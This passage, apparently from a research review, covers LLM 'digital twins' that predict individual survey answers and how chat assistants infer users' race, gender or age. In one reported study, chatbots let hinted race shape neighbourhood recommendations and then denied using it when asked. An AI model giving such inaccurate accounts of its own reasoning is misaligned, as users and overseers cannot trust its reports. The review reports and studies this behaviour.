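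The two tests also overlap. Because the demographic simulation gives the generic answer three-quarters of the time, a simulation that seems to follow the stereotype may be giving the answer it would give for anyone.

The interview and survey answers also narrowed some of the accuracy gaps between groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographic labels to 2.7 with the interview and survey answers. This was smaller than the 3.5-point gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The gap by political ideology fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, but the gap by religious attendance rose from 2.7 to 3.9.

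### Is the generic answer a kind of projection?

A model that falls back on a generic answer only loosely resembles a person who projects. The person relies on their own preference, which is a single observation from the population, whereas the model's generic answer reflects text by millions of people and later training by its developer. That answer may be close to the most common one, in which case it is a sensible prediction for a stranger. Agreement with the generic answer also doesn't prove that the model relied on it. If 90% of people say yes to a question, a simulation that correctly works out each person's view will still match a generic yes 90% of the time.

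*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested for false consensus more directly by adapting four of the stories that Ross and colleagues had used with students. In one, a class votes on whether to write term papers individually or in teams of three. The researchers planned to compare models that chose differently, but the models' choices hardly varied. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA 2 chose individual papers for all 40 of the student characters they played, and Mixtral did so for 37.

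The researchers told each model which option it had chosen, then asked what percentage of people would agree. In one story, Claude 3 estimated that 60% of people would prefer individual papers when it was told that it preferred them too, and 40% when it was told that it preferred teamwork. GPT-4's two estimates for that story barely differed, at 60.0% and 59.7%. Each model's estimates shifted towards the assigned choice in three of the four stories, generally by less than people's estimates do.

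This shows that a stated choice can influence a model's estimate of what others think, but not that models project their own preferences, because the researchers supplied the choice. A model might also treat the choice as evidence about the population, which would be reasonable when it has little other information. All four models are old, and no comparable test seems to exist for current ones.

### Five hundred answers and 19 new studies

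A team at Columbia Business School and its collaborators found less encouraging results. They began with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes as a resource for building digital twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. Participants answered the questions over four sessions, which took about two and a half hours in total. More than half of the questions used to build the twins measure personality, while others cover reasoning, attitudes to money and risk, and how much people would pay for products.

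*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the dataset's standard test, in which a model receives a person's answers to 500 questions and predicts their answers to 88 others in 17 tasks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when retested. It also reports that the twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects examined. But many of the tasks replicated known experiments, and the model's training data might have included descriptions of them.

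Peng and colleagues therefore ran 19 further studies on people from the same panel, most with new or unpublished material. The final version of their paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. It covers 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

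| Information about the person | Range-scaled accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of about 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random guesses | 0.629 | – |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the average error would be 25.2 points with the full record, 25.4 with demographics and 26.6 with no information about the person. The full record made a clearer difference to the correlation. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and one of 0.145 for about 2%. The correlation is above zero even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.

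That is a modest amount of information about the individual, but the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. An early version of the paper estimated that a conventional statistical model would need about 180 people's answers to the new question to do as well. Trying other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much. The best setup was still GPT-4.1 with the temperature at zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232.

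Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in the twins' answers, and Park and colleagues later borrowed several of the tests. The first two, which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation and stereotyping, concern how little the twins differed from more generic predictions. On a scale from 0 to 100, a full twin's answers were on average 13.2 points from those of a twin built from demographics alone, 17.5 from the answers the model gave with no personal information, and 25.2 from the real person's. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

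As in Park and colleagues' tests, people's own inconsistency accounts for some of the gap between the twins' answers and the real person's. When participants from the same panel answered other questions twice, their two answers differed by about 18 points on the same scale. This partly explains why the twins resembled each other more than they resembled people, but not why detailed information barely improved accuracy over demographics.

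The third distortion Peng and colleagues found is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderately frequent religious attendance. The same kind of gap shrank with richer information in Park and colleagues' study, so it is not inevitable in digital twins.

The fourth is bias in the content of the answers. Compared with the people they represented, the twins more often said that others are fair and trustworthy. They were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Predictions were weaker where one answer was more socially acceptable than another, and the twins seem to have leaned towards the acceptable one. An assistant with the same tendency might overestimate how happy its user would be to let an algorithm decide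 something.

Finally, the twins were too knowledgeable and too rational, even though they were given the person's results on reasoning tests. They were almost always right on factual questions that people often got wrong. They also failed to reproduce some well-known effects of context on choice, such as people's tendency to favour a middle option. They did not show the usual preference for a default option in a new experiment, but showed it strongly in a classic version. The published result was probably in their training data, so success on a famous experiment is weak evidence that a twin behaves like a person.

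Detailed records raised accuracy much more on Park and colleagues' survey questions, but the two studies used different models, questions and measures, so their results alone can't show which of these differences explains the larger gain.

### From current views to new situations

A smaller study directly examined how what someone has already said carries over to a new situation. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. The researchers interviewed 54 people about universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing, then asked them how they would respond if circumstances changed.

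Interviews again made predictions much more accurate, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 68.6%, while people matched their own answers 85.7% of the time when asked again two weeks later. Inferring people's current views was easier, with a best accuracy of 77.6%.

Longer interviews did not steadily improve predictions of how people would respond to something new. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on new situations fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as it was given more rounds of the interview. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone's view would change only 49% of the time. When it correctly predicted a change, it also got the direction right 89% of the time. A person may explain at length why they support universal healthcare without revealing how large a tax rise would make them oppose it.

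### Models against friends, relatives and strangers

No good study has yet directly compared how well a language model and someone's friend, partner or medical surrogate predict that person's answers to the same questions. The comparisons with friends and spouses that favoured computers, such as those based on Facebook Likes or joke ratings, used statistical models built for those tasks rather than language models.

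*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' medical preferences better or worse than surrogates do. It suggests that AI may still prove more reliable, partly because it describes surrogates as no better than chance. The pooled figure for surrogate accuracy is higher, at 68%, and weak human performance wouldn't establish that a model would do better. Neither surrogates nor AI could predict every preference, because about 30% of patients later change theirs in unpredictable ways.

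The surrogates' 68% is not directly comparable with the 72.8% that Park and colleagues' simulations achieved. The patients usually chose between accepting and refusing a treatment, while many survey questions have several options, so the most common answer might be right far more often on one set than on the other. The surrogates also did not have a transcript or a long list of the patient's other answers.

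Popular reports can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Lifeboat Foundation's *Say what's on your mind* describes a University of Michigan study in which models such as ChatGPT and Claude inferred people's personalities from things they had said or written. It says the models were at least as accurate as the people closest to the participants. But the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* says the study used participants' ratings of themselves and did not test AI against judgments from friends or family. Any such comparison must therefore rely on other studies of human judges, with different participants and questions.

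Some studies test models and people on the same task, but not on predicting someone they know. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, asked models, laypeople and academic experts how strongly answers to different personality questions go together. All the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did better than most people in both groups. This task tests knowledge of people in general, since someone can know that talkative people tend to enjoy parties without knowing whether a particular friend is talkative.

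In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026) come closest to comparing a model's default with a person's projection as predictors of another person's preferences. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, lifespan and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

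A model could achieve this without knowing anything about the individual, by always picking the more popular life. If 70% of people prefer that life, the model matches 70% of them, while two random people make the same choice only 58% of the time. The result suggests that a model's generic answer can predict a stranger's preference better than one's own taste does. But a friend or partner can also draw on what they know about the person.

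In *Playing Dixit with AI*, an informal test published as a blog post, models and people judged whether 19 statements about the post's author were true. Given three biographical facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 17 right, OpenAI's o1 got 16 and Gemini 2.0 got 15. The author's therapist also got 15, while seven people who had only the same three facts averaged about 10 (53%). The test is too small to show whether any of these models was more accurate than the therapist, because a score of 15 out of 19 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 92%. It also covered only one person, who wrote the statements and chose the facts.

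A fair comparison would need many pairs of people who know each other. In each pair, one person and a model would predict the same new preferences of the other person. The study should also report how often guessing the most common answer would be right. Researchers could first give the model and the friend or relative the same interview, to compare how well they use it, and then let the friend or relative also use everything else they know about the person. Without the second condition, the model could win mainly because the friend or relative couldn't use that knowledge, which is their main advantage.

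## Why do detailed profiles still miss most of what sets a person apart?

Peng and colleagues gave a model about 500 of each person's earlier answers, and it predicted that person's answers in new studies hardly better than when it was given 14 demographic facts. People may be too inconsistent for anyone to predict them much better. The profile may also lack the facts that matter, or the model may fail to use the facts it has. Ahn and colleagues looked for the cause in four public datasets. They worked out how much of a person's answer is stable and how much of that part a model predicts correctly.

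### The parts of an answer

They start by subtracting the item mean, which leaves the person's deviation. Part of the deviation is stable, meaning that it returns when the person answers again, and the rest is noise. The stable part consists of a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people, and tastes specific to each question:

answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific taste + noise

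Suppose Nadia rates jazz and cilantro out of 100 on two occasions, a month apart.

| | Item mean | General tendency | Question-specific taste | Noise, first and second time | Her two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 50 | +5 | +25 | +5, −5 | 85, 75 |
| Cilantro | 60 | +5 | −25 | −5, +5 | 35, 45 |

Someone who knew each item's average rating and Nadia's general tendency would predict 55 for jazz and 65 for cilantro. Those guesses miss nearly everything distinctive about her, because she likes jazz much more than most people do and cilantro much less.

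Two ratings from one person aren't enough to show how much of their deviation is stable and how much is noise, but researchers can estimate the average size of each part by collecting two ratings from many people. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, only the stable part makes people's first and second deviations similar, so the correlation between the two sets of deviations equals the stable share of the variance.

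Twin-2K-500 repeated some of its questions after about four weeks. For 49 of them, answered by more than 2,000 people, the correlation was 0.612.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% |
| Question-specific taste | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

Question-specific tastes vary about 8.5 times as much as general tendencies do. "Taste" is a loose word here, since ten of the 49 questions asked whether people supported particular policies, ten asked what share of the public supported those policies, and the other 29 came from experiments on judgment and decision-making. If someone misreads a question the same way twice, that also counts as a stable taste. The split between tastes and general tendencies could be quite different for music or food.

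### What the models recovered

In all four datasets, the models were less accurate than a prediction that gave everyone the item mean.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations the model explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
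| American National Election Studies | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its exact definition differs between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The item mean has the advantage of using real answers, but this matters little in the last column, where misjudging the averages lowers the models' figures only slightly. In Peng and colleagues' studies, correcting the averages raises the figure from 4.4% to 5.7%.

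The few percent that the models explained do reflect information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions for Peng and colleagues' studies to other participants, the share explained never exceeded 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

In Twin-2K-500, the model's predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in people's general tendencies but only a tenth of the variation in their question-specific tastes. A person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the model never saw, accounted for 58% of the variation in those tastes. Like retest agreement, that figure isn't an upper limit on prediction, because the earlier answer contains noise too.

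### How much is inconsistency?

People answer inconsistently, and this noise limits every predictor. In Twin-2K-500, the model left 94.7% of the variance in deviations unexplained. Noise accounts for 38.8 percentage points of that, or about two-fifths. The other three-fifths reflects differences that persisted when the same people answered again a month later.

This estimate comes from one panel and one set of questions. Participants in Peng and colleagues' studies answered the questions only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that those answers were equally stable. On that assumption, the model recovered 9% of the question-specific part from the full record, close to the result for Twin-2K-500.

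### Profiles that lack relevant facts

The model predicted people's own policy views much better than anything else. The figures below are percentages of the variance in deviations within each set of questions.

| Questions | Question-specific part | Recovered by the model | Recovered by an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support for the same policies | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
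| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The model recovered about a quarter of the variation in people's answers that was specific to each policy question, but less than a hundredth for the 29 questions from other experiments. People's reactions to those experiments were noisier, but half of the variation was still stable and question-specific. A natural explanation is that the profiles were less relevant to the experiments. They recorded party and political views, which help predict whether someone supports a policy, but little that would help predict how someone responds to a puzzle about probabilities.

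Similarly, GPT-3's predictions for the American National Election Studies explained 21% of the variation in people's ideology and 19% in their party identification, two traits that tend to go together, but only 0.05% in their patriotism.

The middle row of the table suggests that sharing a topic isn't enough. People project their own opinions onto the public, so a model that can partly infer whether someone supports a policy should also have some idea of how popular that person thinks the policy is. Yet the model recovered very little of this perceived popularity. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of questions used different answer scales.

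*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) had much better results with test questions that were close to those in the profile. It built digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. The study kept 38 background facts in every profile and randomly split the remaining 911 questions into 728 for the profiles and 183 for testing. A test question about someone's home or job would therefore usually have similar questions in the profile. These are the results for Qwen 3, a small open model, when it saw the original questions and answers and reasoned before replying.

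| Answers in the profile besides the background facts | Range-scaled accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.717 | 0.299 |
| 182 | 0.707 | 0.359 |
| 364 | 0.735 | 0.468 |
| 546 | 0.753 | 0.565 |
| 728 | 0.767 | 0.590 |

A correlation of 0.59 is three times what Peng and colleagues found with a larger model. But only about 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others were about work, income, housing and migration, where one fact often implies another. The result shows that a detailed record can reveal a lot about a person's circumstances, but it is much weaker evidence of how well such a record reveals preferences.

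More information also helped most on questions where a generic answer was likely to be wrong. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the questions by how well the model did with an empty profile. Going from background facts to the full profile raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third and 2.2 points on the easiest third.

They also found that adding answers to the questions on which people differed most was no better than adding answers to random questions. They did not try choosing the answers most relevant to each test question, so the study supports relevance as an explanation but doesn't test it directly.

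In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) gave three recent models 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers to a questionnaire and asked them to predict the rest. They used two questionnaires, one about automated cars and one about light electric vehicles. All three models' predictions agreed better with the real answers when the models had 50% of the answers than when they had 20%. Going from 50% to 80% made a reliable difference for only one model on one questionnaire.

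The researchers also built a simple baseline that chose whichever answer was closest in wording to something the person had already said. When 20% of a person's answers to the questionnaire on light electric vehicles were available, none of the models reliably beat this baseline. The models' apparent insight into a person may therefore come partly from matching similar questions. They did better on the automated car dataset, but it is public and may have been in their training data.

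### Facts that the model fails to use

Ahn and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression to the records behind the profiles. This standard statistical method gives each fact a weight and keeps the weights small, so that chance patterns have less influence. They used some participants' answers to estimate which facts predicted the answers to each question, then used the results to predict other participants' deviations.

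| | Language model | Ridge regression | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 4.4% | 9.0% | not measured |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% | 61.2% |

The regression learned from real answers to the target question, while the language model had to infer which facts mattered. This gave the regression an advantage, but the comparison still shows that the records contained at least two to three times as much information about individuals as the language model used.

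In Twin-2K-500, the regression also left about 46 of the 61 percentage points of stable variation unexplained, even after it had learned the best weights. A more flexible method might explain some of the remainder, but such a large gap suggests that the records lacked most of what made people's answers distinctive. Missing facts therefore probably matter more than unused ones, though both contribute. Fitting separate regressions to the policy questions and the other questions would help show where each problem is worse.

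*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* shows how a model can overlook useful facts when predicting shopping decisions. The study used 40 questions from Twin-2K-500 that each showed a product and its price, such as a box of 30 juice pouches for $9.43, and asked whether the person would buy it. Given a person's full survey transcript, GPT-5.4-nano matched people's first answers 57.3% of the time and their second answers 55.8% of the time.

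The researchers then replaced the transcript with answers to seven of its questions, four about restraint in spending and three about preferring unusual brands. They also gave the model a written rule for when each kind of answer should matter. For example, a dislike of common brands should count when the product is clearly mainstream or distinctive. Accuracy rose to 62.3% and 62.6%, although the model had fewer facts about the person. Larger models that read the full transcript did not reliably beat the small model with seven answers.

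An automated procedure developed the rule from 20 people's answers about 20 products, and the researchers tested the rule on 30 other people and 20 other products. The procedure learned from real purchase decisions, so part of the gain could come from better knowledge of how readily people buy things in general. The improved predictions still matched people's answers far less often than people matched their own, which they did 85% of the time when asked again.

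Reorganising the record without such a rule helped less. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model rewrite each person's transcript as a profile with three parts: background, ways of making decisions, and preferences and priorities. For 100 people, the profiles raised accuracy over the raw transcripts by 1.27 percentage points with one model and 1.19 with another. Profiles of the same length without the three parts gave less accurate predictions on the purchase questions, so shortening the record doesn't explain the gain on those questions.

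Nearly all of the improvement came from the part of the profile on preferences and priorities, which included how much people said they would pay for things. Adding it to the other two parts raised accuracy on purchases by 3.4 and 2.6 points, but made no clear difference on questions about cognitive biases. Letting the profile writer draw bolder inferences about the person had no detectable benefit. The overall gain depended heavily on the purchase questions, which made up a third of the items. When Ye and colleagues weighted all 17 tasks equally, the gain remained reliable for only one of the two models.

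Summaries can also discard what is distinctive about a person. In the German study, one woman was asked whether she gets annoyed if people take her attention away, and she chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. The summary said that she "does not react annoyed", which loses the strength of her answer. With the fullest profiles, all three models were more accurate when given the original answers instead of summaries, by up to 9.8 points.

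Even relevant facts about a person don't guarantee useful predictions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports that digital twins could reproduce average effects in 12 behavioural studies but revealed little about which people differed from the average. The researchers suspected that the profiles had little to do with the tasks, so they added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where party matters directly. Richer profiles and newer models improved some results but still didn't reliably reduce the number of real answers a researcher would need.

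### Fine-tuning that restores variety but not individuality

Training a model further on human answers might teach it which facts matter. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their original versions. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and tested it on their new studies, and Twin-2K-500 had described a version of GPT-4.1-mini lightly trained on 500 profiles.

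| | GPT-4.1, new studies: before and after | GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread compared with people's | 0.63, 0.93 | 0.58, 0.72 |
| Question-specific part recovered, as a percentage of the variance in deviations | 4.3, 1.7 | 5.7, 0.5 |
| Average error in the item mean, out of 100 | 8.6, 20.3 | 11.5, 11.8 |

After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1's predictions differed more from person to person, but those differences matched the real ones less well. The model became worse at predicting both individuals and averages, yet a researcher who checked only the spread of its predictions would have concluded that it had become much better at representing people. The cause of the decline is unclear, although Peng and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less reliably.

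Fine-tuning worked much better for Park and colleagues than for Peng and colleagues. Park and colleagues trained their model on other participants' answers to the test questions, whereas Peng and colleagues trained theirs on different questions.

The SocSci210 results also suggest that this difference matters. A Qwen model trained on 170 of the studies explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in those studies but only 0.7% in the 40 studies it had never seen. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.5% and 1.8%, respectively. Part of the 7.6% could come from memorized training answers, but whatever the Qwen model learned did not carry over to new questions. Fine-tuning, much like the ridge regression, may teach a model which facts predict the answer to a particular question.

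Even training on the right questions can improve a model's score without making its predictions more specific to each person. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer, yet its average error was 0.24, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

### Why Park and colleagues found larger gains

Park and colleagues' best simulation, without fine-tuning, beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, while every model that Ahn and colleagues examined did worse than the item mean. These findings are compatible because the studies used different models, types of questions, and scoring methods, and their profiles differed in how closely they related to the questions.

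The strongest evidence concerns how the profile relates to the question. Park and colleagues had Claude check whether the interviews of 200 participants stated or implied their answers to each question. The next table compares the results with how much the interview improved agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) over demographic labels alone.

| Questions about | Interview states or implies the answer | Improvement in kappa from the interview |
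|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviours | 70% | 0.38 |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and class | 72% | 0.35 |
| Political attitudes and voting | 26% | 0.12 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 24% | 0.11 |

The interview helped about three times as much where it usually contained a basis for the answer. It hadn't helped with the economic games, and Claude found such a basis there in only 5.5% of cases. When the model had a person's other survey answers instead of the interview, those answers stated or implied 55% of the answers it had to predict. Peng and colleagues' new studies often asked about things the earlier questionnaires hadn't covered.

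This evidence has limits. The same model judged what the interviews implied and made the predictions, so its judgments may partly reflect what it was able to use. The interviews also beat demographic labels by about five points on questions whose answers they neither stated nor clearly implied. The cleanest test would keep the people, the questions and the model the same while swapping relevant facts for an equal number of irrelevant ones, but no study here did this.

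Researchers have partly tested whether newer models explain the difference. The four points Park and colleagues gained by using a newer model account for less than half of their advantage over always guessing the most common answer. On Peng and colleagues' new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained 2.2% and 2.8% of the variance in deviations, slightly less than GPT-4.1 did at the same default temperature (3.1%). The German results also came from small open models. A better model can help, but closely related questions seem to help more. Claude Opus 5.5 or a later model might do much better on Peng and colleagues' questions, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

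The scores can also conflict. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on survey questions, including many with unordered categories, which Ahn and colleagues excluded. Ahn and colleagues mostly measured the distance between prediction and answer, which favors predictions near the middle. If six of ten people answer 3 on a five-point scale, two answer 1 and two answer 5, predicting 3 for everyone gets four people wrong but is off by an average of only 0.8 points.

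| Prediction | Exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for everyone | 6 of 10 | 0.8 points |
| A model that gets five of the 3s and two of the extreme answers right, predicts 5 for the other 3, and puts the other two people at the wrong extreme | 7 of 10 | 1.0 points |

The model beats the generic prediction on exact matches and loses on average error.

Scoring is unlikely to be the main explanation, though. Park and colleagues' model also clearly beat the sample average when they scored its personality predictions by average error, although personality scores are easier to predict than single answers. On survey questions with ordered answers, the simulated and real answers had a correlation of 0.64. This kind of correlation, like the tetrachoric correlations reported for GPT-3's voting predictions, tends to be higher than an ordinary one, but 0.64 is still far above the 0.197 in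 Peng and colleagues' studies.

How much each difference contributes is still conjecture. Ahn and colleagues' datasets did not include Park and colleagues' rebuilt simulations, so nobody yet knows what share of those participants' question-specific tastes the interviews and surveys recovered.

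## What do chat assistants assume about the user in front of them?

A digital twin has to answer as a particular person would, while a chat assistant has to give that person something useful. The assistant can often do this without knowing much about the user, for example by suggesting several films instead of one. But many requests leave out details, and the assistant fills them in with assumptions based on whatever information it has. Users are unlikely to notice a bad assumption because they don't see what someone else would have got for the same request.

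### Where the picture of the user comes from

Users provide some information deliberately, by saying who they are or writing a profile in the assistant's settings. They reveal other details in passing. A CV contains a name, and a dialect, a mention of a religious festival or a question about homework can hint at race, faith or age. OpenAI's ChatGPT can save such details to a memory that it uses in later chats. In an OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) report that the most common single memory was the user's name, and that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

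A model can adapt its reply to the user without a separate step to work out who they are. The conversation and any stored memories are part of the text it continues, so any detail in them can affect the reply, even if it is irrelevant to the request. Researchers call it implicit personalisation when the reply depends on a trait the user never stated.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments from very active Reddit users, and it named the right account for 69% of the comments. This works only for people whose writing the model has probably seen before. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it rated as completely unfamiliar. For most users, an assistant must rely on much weaker links between how people write and who they are.

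### What survey simulations can tell us

Survey simulations show which associations a model has learned. If a model exaggerates the differences between men and women when it answers survey questions as them, it may also exaggerate those differences when it chooses films for them. But in a simulation the model is given the person's traits, while an assistant often has only a clue to them, which should influence its answer less than a stated trait would.

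Suppose half of an assistant's users are women, and 50% of women and 30% of men would enjoy a certain romantic comedy. A user mentions a hobby that raises the chance that the user is a woman from 50% to 70%. If the hobby is otherwise unrelated to taste in films, the chance that this user would enjoy the film rises only from 40% to 44%.

| How the assistant treats the clue | Predicted chance that she enjoys the film |
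|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% |
| Gives it the right weight | 44% |
| Assumes that she is a woman | 50% |
| Assumes that she is a woman and doubles the difference between the sexes | 60% |

The last prediction moves five times as far as the evidence justifies. An assistant can therefore caricature a user by overestimating how likely the user is to belong to a group, even if its estimates of how the groups differ are exactly right.

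Simulated users are also a poor substitute for real ones in tests of assistants. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o also simulated each participant, based on their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and how AI should behave.

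Overall, the simulated users preferred each version about as much as the real users did. But GPT-4o correctly picked an individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32.3% when it held its own conversations instead. Judging by the reported odds, always picking the most popular version would have been right about a third of the time. People's separate ratings and rankings of the four versions agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

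### The same request with different hints

Researchers test how an assistant uses information about a user's identity by varying that information while keeping the request the same. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests, asking which universities to consider or where to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others hinted at it through dialect or a detail such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

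The researchers then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place and asked the chatbots whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

| Chatbot | No sign of race | Race stated or hinted at, chatbot denied using it | Race stated or hinted at, chatbot admitted using it |
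|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |

The chatbots nearly always said they had used race when Black users had stated it, but rarely when users had only hinted at it. The middle column therefore mostly shows the effect of hints. Hints had a much smaller effect than direct statements, but they did have one, even though the chatbots denied it. References to organisations and activities had a consistent effect, while dialect had little or none.

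Dialect did change how the chatbots described the places. Users of every race gave the same transport requirements, but the chatbots emphasized buses and subways more for Black users, bike lanes more for Hispanic users and cars more for Asian users.

The study doesn't show whether the recommendations suited anyone. Some Black users may want to live in a neighbourhood with many Black residents, and others may not care. A reply that ignores race isn't necessarily neutral either. When users gave no sign of their race, the chatbots recommended universities where 76% to 84% of students were White on average, nearly the same mix as for users who said they were White. If people of every race would like to study among others of their own race, replies that ignore race serve White users better.

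### The same request with different names

Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They used names common among men or women and among four racial or ethnic groups. For each message, a language model compared two replies and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The model wasn't shown which reply went with which name.

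Replies vary by chance, so the researchers took the rate at which pairs of replies fit a stereotype and subtracted the rate at which they reversed it. One user, for example, asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A pair fits the stereotype if the reply to a woman suggests education projects and the reply to a man suggests engineering projects. If both sexes get education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, for a net rate of zero. If women get them 60% of the time and men 40%, the net rate is 36% minus 16%, or 20%.

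The net rate for gender was below 0.1% over random English requests for the six OpenAI models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The quality of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. Biases were about 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred replies. That stage seems to have reduced stereotyping here, though it may narrow the range of opinions a model expresses.

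These rates are much smaller than Kantharuban and colleagues' results might suggest, partly because the two studies measured different things. Many ordinary requests, such as dividing 44 by 4, leave no room for a stereotype. A name is also a weaker signal of identity than a direct statement, and the OpenAI study counted only differences that its grader rated harmful. The grader's ratings matched people's less closely for race than for gender. Ratings for race were generally low, though in one exception ChatGPT might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

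Other signals may affect the quality of answers more than names do. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to questions about eating disorders, describes earlier research in which models answered factual questions less accurately when a profile said the user was less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the United States.

### Newer models

OpenAI still uses a version of the name test, including on GPT-5.6 in 2026. The user gives a name common among men or women, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test uses more than 600 prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini, so it may miss biases that are new in later models. Because these prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use, and the estimate depends heavily on that adjustment.

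*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from small open models. The researchers wrote pairs of conversations that covered the same topics but differed in cues to race, gender or age, such as a food or a hobby. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They tested nine kinds of cue, with 50 pairs for each.

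| Model | Kinds of cue that changed the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7 of 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 of 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 of 9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 of 9 |
| Phi-4 | 7 of 9 |

All five models recommended different films when cues suggested the user was Black or a child, but none did when cues suggested the user was White. This fits Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that the default answer already resembles the one for White users. When a conversation contained cues to two traits, the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the two separate effects added together.

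Some of these changes may help the user. Someone who has been talking about playground games may well want a children's film, whatever their age. The conversations don't show whether the assistant is making an assumption about who the user is or responding reasonably to the user's interests. One way to test this would be to have an adult user mention the same games while talking about their job as a teacher.

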